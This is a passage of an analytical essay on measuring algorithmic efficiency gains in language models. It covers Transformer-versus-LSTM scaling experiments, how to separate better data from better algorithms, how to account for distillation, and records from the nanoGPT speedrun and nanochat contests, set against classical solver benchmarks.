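Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000x gain implied by the trend of Ho and colleagues. They began with ablations, which replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much worse the system performs. They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and calculated how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

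Most of the parts made little difference. Newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5 percent. A newer activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each unit in the network responds to its input, gave a gain of 1.17x. Rotary encoding, which represents the order of words, gave 1.44x, compared with 1.7x in the experiments of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The largest gains came from a better way of rescaling the numbers inside the network (1.87x) and from AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters (1.67x).

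They then built a "retro" Transformer with four of the older parts at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the retro version would have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one. It needed only 1.33 times as much, or 2.7 times as much when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They attribute this to old and new parts fitting together badly. An old part performs worse in a modern Transformer than it did in an old one, so swapping one part at a time makes each new part look more valuable than it is. Bixby also multiplied gains, but he timed complete versions of CPLEX in the order of their release, so his total does not have this particular problem.

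Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network process each piece of text. They used other papers to estimate an efficiency gain of up to 2x. The four refinements and mixture of experts together make a Transformer less than 3 times more efficient, far short of 22,000x.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a compressed record of what came before, while a Transformer can draw directly on all the earlier pieces. Gundlach and colleagues compared how the two improve with scale by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type.

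The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The Transformer itself used about 10^15 FLOP to reach the first loss and about 3 × 10^16 to reach the second, so the gain almost quadrupled as compute grew roughly thirtyfold. The modern and retro Transformers, by contrast, had nearly the same exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. The refinements since 2017 slightly reduced the loss at a given amount of compute but hardly changed how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

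The other change with a gain that depends on scale was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, rather than in the design of the network. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times more compute train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

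Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute Chinchilla's advice saved over Kaplan's 2020 recommendation by assuming that the loss follows the Chinchilla scaling law. By their formula, the saving is about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing around 10^19, about 3x at 10^22 and about 7x at 10^23, so it does not follow a simple power law. It shrinks and then grows because Kaplan's recommendation gives the smallest models too much text and the largest ones too little. The estimate also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recommendation exactly, but Gundlach has since written that they may have trained older models much less efficiently than that.

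Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it comes from switching to the Transformer and to Chinchilla scaling, and the rest comes from mixture of experts and the four refinements. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 22,000x, or 14.4 doublings. Gundlach and colleagues can account for 11.7 of those doublings, or about four fifths, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

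The 3,360x figure appears to be how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained on a 2023 budget. If the LSTM were trained on that budget instead, the fitted curves imply that a Transformer could match it with a few hundred times less compute.

The paper was first posted in November 2025 and later revised, so older numbers from it still circulate. Epoch AI's review quotes the first version, which reported gains of 6.3x and 26x in the experiments and over 20,000x when extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP. For 2023, the first version reported 6,930x, about twice the revised figure.

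Scale dependence may also help explain the Transformer's 61x gain in translation over Seq2Seq, an LSTM system. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 91x at the compute used for the first Transformers in 2017, according to Forethought. The two figures have the same order of magnitude, though this may be partly luck, because the tasks differ.

### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

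To sort n items, merge sort needs n log n operations and bubble sort needs n². As lists get longer, merge sort's advantage over bubble sort keeps growing, but its advantage over quicksort, which also needs n log n on average, stays about the same. Whether merge sort appears to show continuing progress therefore depends on which algorithm it is compared with.

This explains why the series of ever larger Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues describe seems to improve by 63 percent a year compared with the LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so the series' advantage over it grows with scale. Mixture of experts also gives the series a 2x advantage over the ordinary Transformer, but that advantage stays constant because the two curves have the same slope. Compared with a Transformer trained according to Kaplan's recommendation, the series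 improves at a rate that changes as the models get larger.

A forecast that efficiency will keep rising 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM gives no reason to expect next year's methods to be better than this year's. The gains are real in the sense that an LSTM would need that much more compute. But nobody who trains a frontier model is choosing between a Transformer and an LSTM, so these gains do not reduce the compute needed for the next model below what today's methods already require.

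Forethought argues that the rate against an ordinary Transformer may not be zero either. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates the gain at 7x for 10^22 FLOP, and the other at 20x for 10^20 FLOP. If either study is right, Gundlach and colleagues underestimated the importance of scale, because they treated the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2x.

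The gains measured in solver records also depend on a reference program, but the test instances are fixed in size, so the gains grow only when there is a new program. In language models, the measured gain can keep growing for years after the last invention as training compute increases.

By these estimates, the Transformer brought a jump in efficiency as large as the biggest in the solver records. But its advantage was smaller at the amounts of compute used in 2017 than it is now, and it grew as developers steadily increased compute. A chart of efficiency over time therefore spreads part of the gain from this one invention over many later years. This may make progress in language models look smoother than it was, much as averaging over many problems did for MIP.

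### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. Their largest LSTM used roughly 10^17 FLOP, judging by its size and the amount of training text. Frontier models in 2023 used roughly 10^22 FLOP, so they extrapolated the curves across about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29x gain probably relies on a short extension, because an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach that loss. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that the scale dependence might itself change with scale.

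According to later research that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's recommendation was wrong partly because Kaplan's team worked with small models and left some parameters out of the count. Such details did little harm at small scale but much more at large scale. A study of even smaller models could contain a similar error.

The result depends most on the difference between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with this difference 25 percent smaller and 25 percent larger, while keeping the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP the same. The total fell from 3,360x to 485x or rose to 35,860x. When they changed the exponent without keeping that loss fixed, the total ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The narrower range is more useful because the wider one contradicts losses they had measured. In all cases, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still account for most of the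 gain.

The difference between the exponents could be wrong if LSTMs can be trained better. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on doing the same for LSTMs. They first used settings recommended in 2017, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer at the easier threshold. Other settings that nobody has tried might matter as much.

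A setting that helped LSTMs of every size equally would reduce the gain but not its growth with scale. Only a setting that helped large LSTMs more than small ones could overturn the main result. Gundlach and colleagues tested one obvious candidate, an LSTM with two layers instead of one, and it did worse at every size. Their exponent for the Transformer also agrees with the values of 0.092 to 0.106 found in a larger study by other researchers.

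Earlier research on whether the type of network affects the slope is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which the Transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's. They also cite a 2017 study that found no difference in slope between the LSTM and another network of the same general kind, and a 2022 study that found little difference among several Transformers, including hybrids with LSTM parts. The 2017 and 2022 studies are weak evidence against the result, because they measured how loss falls with more data rather than more compute, and neither compared a pure LSTM with a pure Transformer. Independent evidence for the result is also scarce. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which credits the Transformer and perhaps another 10x since 2018, relies largely on the paper by Gundlach and colleagues.

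All of the experiments used one dataset, and the choice of data may change the slope of a scaling curve. Gundlach says the team tested the inventions that had proved most important historically, which favors methods whose gains hold up or grow with scale. Epoch AI's review cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The published record of successful methods leaves most of these out.

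In a follow-up, Gundlach examined a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and found no strong scale dependence. The winning methods saved about as much in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in one with 124 million, or slightly less if anything. This agrees with the ablations, because the contestants refine a Transformer instead of replacing it. If the steeper slope is real, it seems to come from very few changes.

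### The comparison at fixed compute

Solver timings compare algorithms on a fixed problem, so the fairest comparison with machine learning holds training compute fixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became roughly 20 times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP, while hardware improved 32 times. The table converts this gain and the extrapolated ones into ratios, using the same 32-fold hardware improvement (five doublings) for each.

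| Gain over the LSTM | Total | Ratio of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| At 10^16 FLOP | about 20x | 0.9 |
| At the 2023 frontier scale | 3,360x | 2.3 |
| At the 2023 frontier scale, difference in exponents 25% smaller | 485x | 1.8 |
| At the 2023 frontier scale, difference in exponents 25% larger | 35,860x | 3.0 |

At small fixed compute, language models fall within Grace's range of 0.5 to 1. They improved about as fast, relative to hardware, as SAT solvers did in the time leap experiment, and more slowly than MIP solvers did in Bixby's benchmark. The same inventions produce larger gains at frontier scale, where the main estimate is above every timed solver record.

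Scale dependence alone therefore does not make machine learning different from classical computing. Sherry and Thompson found it throughout the textbooks, and in their survey the median algorithm family's ratio more than triples between a thousand items and a billion. But solver researchers kept their problems fixed, while most researchers who studied language models let compute grow. The equivalent test for solvers would run the 1991 version of CPLEX on the largest optimization problems that companies solve today. In most cases it would run out of time, and the size of the gain would be unknown. Koch and colleagues left such problems out of their averages for that reason.

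The ratio of 0.9 is less solid than its agreement with Grace's range suggests. Gundlach and colleagues tested only some of the inventions since 2012, and any they missed would raise it. The ratio also depends on the choice of 10^16 FLOP, which is far below the budget of any useful language model. Researchers have to choose the compute at which to compare two ways of training a network, whereas an integer program has a size of its own. At 10^18 FLOP, the first version of their paper implies a gain of 155x. The annual rate depends heavily on the starting year, because most of this gain came from a single event in 2017. Forethought spreads the gain over the eight years from 2017 to 2025 and gets one doubling every 13 months, a ratio of 1.8. Gundlach and colleagues spread it over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 and get 1.58x a year, a ratio of 1.3.

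A forecast of these gains depends on whether training compute keeps growing. In the earlier example, the gain rises 64 percent a year while compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute grew only 2x a year, the gain would rise 27 percent a year, and if compute stopped growing, the gain would stop rising until someone found a better method. Anyone who extrapolates the past rate of efficiency gains is therefore also assuming that training compute will keep growing as it has.

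Forethought points out that this argument does not settle how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress in future. But more compute may also reveal methods whose advantage was too small to notice before, as the Transformer's might have been at very small scale. If compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP, there might be many more such methods to find than if it stopped at 10^27, and past rates would then be a poor guide to progress in either case.

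Growing budgets also can't explain all of the fast estimates for language models. Scher's median of 16x a year for catch-up comes from holding capability fixed. Anson Ho adds in his review for Epoch AI that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation than methods that improve with scale.

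## Separating better training data from better algorithms

A solver's input is the problem itself, so nobody can improve the input without changing the problem. If an engineer deletes awkward constraints from an integer program, the solver may finish sooner, but it will have solved a different problem. Training data, by contrast, is separate from the test used to evaluate a model, so developers can clean the data, add to it or generate it with another model while keeping the test the same.

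Suppose a language model with 100 million parameters can pass a science test after reading 200 million tokens of useful text (a token is a word or part of a word). If 2 percent of ordinary web text is useful and the rest teaches the model nothing, the model has to read 10 billion tokens, and training takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). If a developer filters the web pages until 20 percent of the text is useful, 1 billion tokens are enough, and training takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is 10x, although the network and the training method are the same. A regression on published models would count this gain as algorithmic progress.

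Filtering is one of several ways to improve data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between quantity (more text of the same kind), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills that were missing).

Most MIP solvers also start by cleaning up their input, for example by removing constraints that cannot affect the answer, but the time this takes counts toward the solver's measured running time. Developers clean training data before the training run starts, and usually nobody counts that work in the run's training compute.

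Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so their 44x figure excludes gains from better data. Language model developers each choose their own training text, so separating the effects of better data and better algorithms takes an experiment that varies them independently.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran such an experiment on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and a published recipe (the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, the learning-rate schedule and other settings). They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text collection, with several compute budgets up to 10^19 FLOP.

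The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web. Its makers filtered the pages with a classifier they had trained to predict which text would improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because comparing loss on one fixed text would have favored models trained on similar text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so the researchers repeated some runs with different random starting values.

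At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7x. The table converts these gains to ratios of doublings, with three hardware doublings in six years.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Ratio of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 0.6 |
| Data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.2 |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.3 |

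The ratio for recipes alone is in the lower part of Grace's range of 0.5 to 1 and equals the ratio for MIP solvers between 2001 and 2020. With data included, the ratio is above her range but below the 1.8 from Bixby's benchmark. The ratios with and without data are both far below the 3.2 that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models.

The result depends on the starting year, however. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from the LSTM, which accounts for most of the gain at fixed compute in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also leaves out that switch in its estimate that the learning algorithm has improved by about 30 percent a year since 2018, a ratio of about 0.8.

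### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes mostly do not interact. They fitted a model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed number of points to the score, and it explained 88 percent of the variance. This analysis used only one run per combination, so some of the remaining 12 percent may be noise.

If the two compute savings were independent, they would multiply to about 44x, but the joint gain of 1.57x a year compounds to only 15x over the six years. If Patel and Han measured each gain from the 2019 starting point, switching to the 2025 recipe reduces compute by another 1.25x, rather than 3.7x, for a developer who already has the 2025 data.

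The 88 percent figure is compatible with the missing factor of three. Suppose each doubling of compute raises the score by one point. Compared with the 2019 combination, new data then adds 3.6 points and a new recipe adds 1.9. Together they add 3.9 points, but they would add 5.5 if the gains were independent. An additive model fitted to these four scores still explains 94 percent of the variance and misses each score by only about 0.4 points. It fits well because data alone makes such a large difference, so the good fit is poor evidence that the savings multiply.

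Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall within recipes when they combined four older parts in one Transformer. Multiplying a published gain from data by a published gain from algorithms will therefore probably overstate the total.

### Small models and limited text

The largest budget in the experiment was about a millionth of what frontier models use. Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for useful material, but a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Many frontier models need even more text than their size suggests, because developers keep them small and cheap to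 run by training them on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla balance recommends.

The gain from newer data may instead grow with scale. Under the Chinchilla balance of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP trains a model with roughly 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so even the 2019 collection was large enough, and the 12x gain probably comes from better text rather than more of it. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText more than a thousand times. A larger collection would help a great deal at that scale, but a small experiment cannot measure how much.

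Recipes may also matter more at larger scale. Patel and Han warn against dismissing research on models because of the 3.7x, since much of that research made large training runs possible by stopping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long. If an old recipe fails at 10^25 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain over it is undefined at that scale, much like the speedup on an integer program that the old solver never finished.

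Patel and Han also caution that their result may depend on tuning and on the choice of benchmarks. The benchmarks could favor data, since the makers of recent datasets choose filters by testing whether the filtered text improves performance. If those makers used multiple-choice tests similar to the benchmarks, some of the 12x reflects text chosen to suit such tests.

A forecast also depends on whether the gains from data can continue. The web grows slowly compared with training budgets, and there is a limit to how much curation can improve a fixed collection. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which is text generated by models, but they have no particular reason to think it will fail. They also relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on data, since much of it consists of training on different data and checking the scores.

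Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it passes the level of the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter existing text or pay experts to write out their reasoning. Beyond that level, AI systems would have to construct better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought predicts a one-time slowdown, but notes that data in many areas has already been approaching expert level. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small. Timed solver records can't be used to test for this slowdown, because solver developers never depended on a supply of better inputs.

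### The argument that most progress is data progress

A year before this experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a similar one in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He suggested training the leading network designs of 2022 and 2025 on the datasets of both years, with compute fixed, and said he would bet heavily that the datasets would matter more. Forecasters usually estimate how much progress came from compute and call all the rest algorithmic. Millidge argued that much of the rest came from better data. He based this on his experience in the field and called his case "theoretically just vibes" because he had not collected detailed evidence.

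Millidge's main example compares two families of language models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. He says their designs and training methods are nearly identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on unselected web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam all its life. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes them.

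He also cites laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of which he attributes to large AI laboratories.

These examples show that data matters, but they don't measure how much. Qwen3 trained on more text as well as better text, so some of its advantage comes from additional compute. Spending is also a poor measure, because a laboratory may pay a billion dollars for a small improvement if its competitors do the same. Patel and Han provide much stronger evidence for Millidge's view, since they varied data and recipes separately and found that better data helped three times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* supports the same view with another rough estimate. It attributes 8x of the savings in nanochat, a cheap model that matches GPT-2, to better data and 5x to better learning algorithms, though its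 author did not check the breakdown in detail.

The evidence based on loss favors algorithms. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia articles and other standard English text, which practice with exam questions should do little to improve. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset and still accounted for about four fifths of the doublings in Ho and colleagues' trend, though only by extrapolating a long way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also suggests that better data should improve benchmark scores and practical uses more than text prediction. Millidge's argument therefore applies best to estimates based on benchmarks, such as the 6x a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

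In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho is not convinced that better data can account for all of the progress. He notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

Measuring loss on a fixed text doesn't entirely remove the effect of data either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. It leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their loss on code a poor measure of their general abilities. A later model could do better on this test just because it was trained on more code.

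These figures also suggest that the pace has changed since 2025, the last year that Patel and Han studied. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It does not give separate figures for compute, algorithms and data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the acceleration came from faster gains in efficiency or faster growth in budgets.

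Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that data matters more than algorithms because competitors catch up quickly. It cites Epoch AI figures showing that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface, while its developer can keep training tricks secret, so data should spread faster than algorithms. But developers of open models also publish their network designs and training methods, and researchers change employers, so secrets about algorithms may spread nearly as fast as data.

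### Scores from curated text

Other recent work confirms that curation helps, but most of it reports benchmark scores instead of compute savings. *FineWeb2 (2025)* compares text collections in many languages by the benchmark scores of models trained on them. On a scale where guessing scores zero, Italian models averaged 18.6 with the curated FineWeb2 text and 13.7 with text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two other curated collections reached 17.3 and 17.8, so most of the improvement comes from curating at all rather than from the latest method. Like the accuracy figures Grace collected, these scores do not by themselves give a compute-equivalent gain.

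*OPUS (2026)* describes a program that selects text at every step of training. Models trained on its selections averaged 41.43 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 40.38 for text chosen by the UltraFineWeb filter and 39.60 for 60 billion tokens of randomly chosen text. But in a different set of runs, models trained on only 30 billion random tokens averaged 40.36, higher than the 39.60 for 60 billion. Differences of a point or two are therefore weak evidence of a saving in compute.

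*OPUS* also makes it harder to separate data from algorithms. Its selection program is an algorithm that runs during training, but it works by changing which data the model trains on. OpenAI's rules for ImageNet would presumably have allowed such a program, because it adds no outside information. In Patel and Han's experiment, a filter applied before training counts as data.

Published training recipes also combine better data with better algorithms. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the newest recipe in that experiment and attributes significant gains in capability to a specialized data mix added late in training. Comparing the finished OLMo-2 model with GPT-2 would have counted the effect of this mix as a gain from algorithms.

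### The teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Epoch AI uses an early example, DistilBERT, to illustrate how much compute the method can save. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, an efficiency gain of about 33x.

That number leaves out the cost of the teacher, without which the student could not exist. If training BERT cost 100 units of compute and each student costs 3, then a developer who trains k students pays 100/k + 3 units for each, and the gain is

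gain = 100 / (100/k + 3)

With one student the gain is 0.97x, slightly worse than using BERT itself. With ten students it is 7.7x, and with a hundred, 25x. These figures are slightly too high because DistilBERT did not quite match BERT. A fair comparison would use a BERT whose training stopped at the lower score, which would have taken less than 100 units.

Anson Ho points out that researchers who estimate progress from published models normally count only the compute used to train the model itself. A small model trained on the outputs of a huge one therefore looks like a large advance in efficiency. The Phi models raise the same problem. Millidge cites them as proof that small models improve greatly with better data, but their developers used larger models to write much of the training text. Compute can also go uncounted when a model generates and checks possible answers and a later model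 is trained on the correct ones.

Whether to count the teacher depends on the question. Someone who already has access to a strong model can copy many of its abilities cheaply. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week* suggests that a trillion tokens of output might be enough to copy a frontier model, though it offers that number as a wild guess. At $25 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $25 million. But the first developer to reach a new capability has no better model to learn from. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up faster, but it doesn't let them go beyond the best existing model on the same budget.

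The equivalent in a solver contest would be to give the new program the old program's answer and measure only the time it takes to confirm it, which nobody would accept as a speedup. The 12x gain from better data has less of this flaw because Patel and Han did not study synthetic data, but it does leave out the compute used for filtering.

### Outside resources in classical programs

One could reply that classical programs also draw on uncounted resources. MIP vendors, for instance, tune their solvers on public problem libraries. Chess programs can take their first moves from an opening book. Near the end of a game, they can consult endgame tables, which give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The game clock doesn't include the time it took to compute those tables.

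For accounting purposes, endgame tables are much like a teacher model, but less depends on them. A chess program still plays well without an opening book or tables, and testers can turn them off or give both sides the same ones. A MIP solver tuned on the wrong problems may be slow, but when it finishes, its answer is still correct. A language model can do nothing without training data, and if the data never covered a skill, more computation may not help.

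Chess has become more like machine learning in this respect since Grace's survey. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, began using a small neural network to judge positions. They trained it on positions that a chess program had already evaluated, so the resulting gains in strength depend partly on better data and earlier computation. Grace's ratings end in 2013, so they don't include these gains, but a record extended to the present would.

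For integer programming, the best parallel to better data is a better description of the problem. A company can often write the same scheduling problem in several ways, and a version whose constraints rule out more fractional answers may be much faster to solve with the same solver. Timed comparisons give every solver the same file, so they leave out these savings. They may therefore understate how much the computation needed to schedule a factory has fallen, just as a gain from recipes alone understates the fall in computation needed to train a useful language model. This makes the recipe ratio of 0.6 the fairer comparison with the solver records. A fair comparison for the combined ratio of 1.3 would require a classical record that included better problem descriptions, and none of the timed comparisons provides one.

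## Machine learning tasks that were held fixed, and tasks that were replaced

The organizers of the nanoGPT speedrun, a training contest, decided in advance that better data would not count as progress. The contest's founder, Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, asks contestants to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, as fast as they can, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes when he replicated the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

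Contestants may change almost anything about the network, the training method and the software, but they must all use the same streams of training and test tokens. Results vary from run to run, so a new record needs enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1 percent, that the average loss meets the target. In January 2025 one contestant beat the record by dividing the same text into different tokens, which nearly halved the vocabulary and saved computation. Jordan called the run interesting but outside the rules. Changing the tokens resembles rewriting an integer program so that the same solver finishes sooner.

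### Two years of records

The first and second rows of the table do not quite join up because Jordan changed the timing rules in between.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Doublings of speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 45 min | 2.93 min | 5.9 |
| February – July 2025 | 3.00 min | about 3 min | about 0 |
| July – October 2025 | about 3 min | 2.33 min | 1.5 |
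| October 2025 – March 2026 | 2.33 min | 1.43 min | 1.7 |
| March – June 2026 | 1.43 min | 1.29 min | 0.6 |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the long pause in 2025 and the progress that followed. The final time in the table, 77.5 seconds, is the least certain because it comes from BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, a repost of a company's claim that its automated research system had beaten the best human time of 79.7 seconds.

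In the first eight months the record time halved about every two months, much faster than in any long record of solver progress. But most of that speed came from updating an old design with techniques that researchers elsewhere had already published, which is what most of the first 20 records did. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the 77 records up to March 2026 by where the main idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted from existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31x.

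Over those 22 months, the full 31x speedup gives a ratio of doublings of 5.4 under the two-year hardware convention. The ratio is 0.7 for inventions alone and 2.5 for inventions and adaptations together. METR sorted the changes with help from an AI model, and the line between adapting an idea and inventing one is partly subjective. Still, the contest's overall speedup is a poor guide to how fast researchers come up with better methods. The best-known invention is Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters that gets about 1.5 times as much out of each token. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger models, later adopted it.

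Progress has slowed since 2024 but has not stopped. From February 2025 to June 2026 the record fell from 3.00 to 1.29 minutes, so speed doubled every 13 or 14 months. MIP solvers improved at about that pace in Bixby's benchmark, though the contest figure covers less than a year and a half.

Each improvement now takes a lot of work. In May 2026 a team of students lowered the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2, after dozens of failed experiments, according to djdumpling (2026), one of its members. METR (2026) later estimated that a further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Halving the time would take about 69 such improvements, or about $170,000 if the cost of each stays the same. A stricter version of the contest also fixes the network and counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about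 10,000 runs of this version that two AI systems carried out in two weeks. The better one reduced the number of steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930.

Gundlach expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, as contests with tight rules do. He also points out that loading data and other fixed overheads take up a growing share of such short runs, so researchers should record FLOP as well as time.

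Up to early 2025, training time fell 15x, from 45 minutes to 3, and the amount of training text fell almost as much, 13.7x, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. For a model of roughly constant size, FLOP fall about as much as tokens do. Gundlach estimated the FLOP for the whole contest and concluded that better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1x. That figure may be too low, because three records in the autumn of 2024 together made training 1.33 times faster, mainly by spreading Muon's work across the GPUs, installing a newer version of PyTorch, and storing intermediate results at lower precision. Either other changes used the chips less efficiently, or the FLOP estimates are somewhat off.

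### GPT-2 for $73

In Karpathy's nanochat, a small public program for training a chatbot, only the target score is fixed. Contestants try to beat the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on an average of 22 tests called CORE. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's own comparison of the costs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour, and nanochat now beats its score in 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100s:

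32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

3.04 × $24 ≈ $73

The price fell 589-fold, which Karpathy rounds to 600, or about 2.5x a year for seven years. His arithmetic is correct, but the starting price is less reliable than the final one because *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* takes the details of OpenAI's training run from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on the website Hugging Face. The price has probably fallen further since. Apidog, a software company, reports a record training time of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly rate.

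Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the 600x into four factors:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data) = 600

He uses "optimizations" to mean work that fits the program to the chips without changing what the model learns. He bases the hardware factor on a trend of 30 percent a year and offers the other three as a plausible guess. On his numbers, the learning algorithm has a ratio of 0.7, close to the 0.6 that Patel and Han measured for recipes. The three factors other than hardware together give 100x, a ratio of 1.9.

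FLOP counts provide a rough check on the 40x that Byrnes assigns to the learning algorithm and data together. According to a copy of the nanochat leaderboard on Mintlify, the $73 run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP. Karpathy believes that GPT-2 read about 100 billion tokens, including repeats, so training it would have taken about 6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The saving in FLOP is then about 21x, or about half of Byrnes's figure. However, Gundlach warns that GPT-2 may have read three times as much text or a third as much, so the saving could be from 7x to 62x.

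If the saving in FLOP is 21x, each operation must also have become about 28 times cheaper. Byrnes attributes 6x of that to hardware prices, while Gundlach estimates about 11x by 2024 from peak speeds and rental prices. That leaves 2.6x to 4.7x for software that keeps the chips busier, slightly more than Byrnes guessed.

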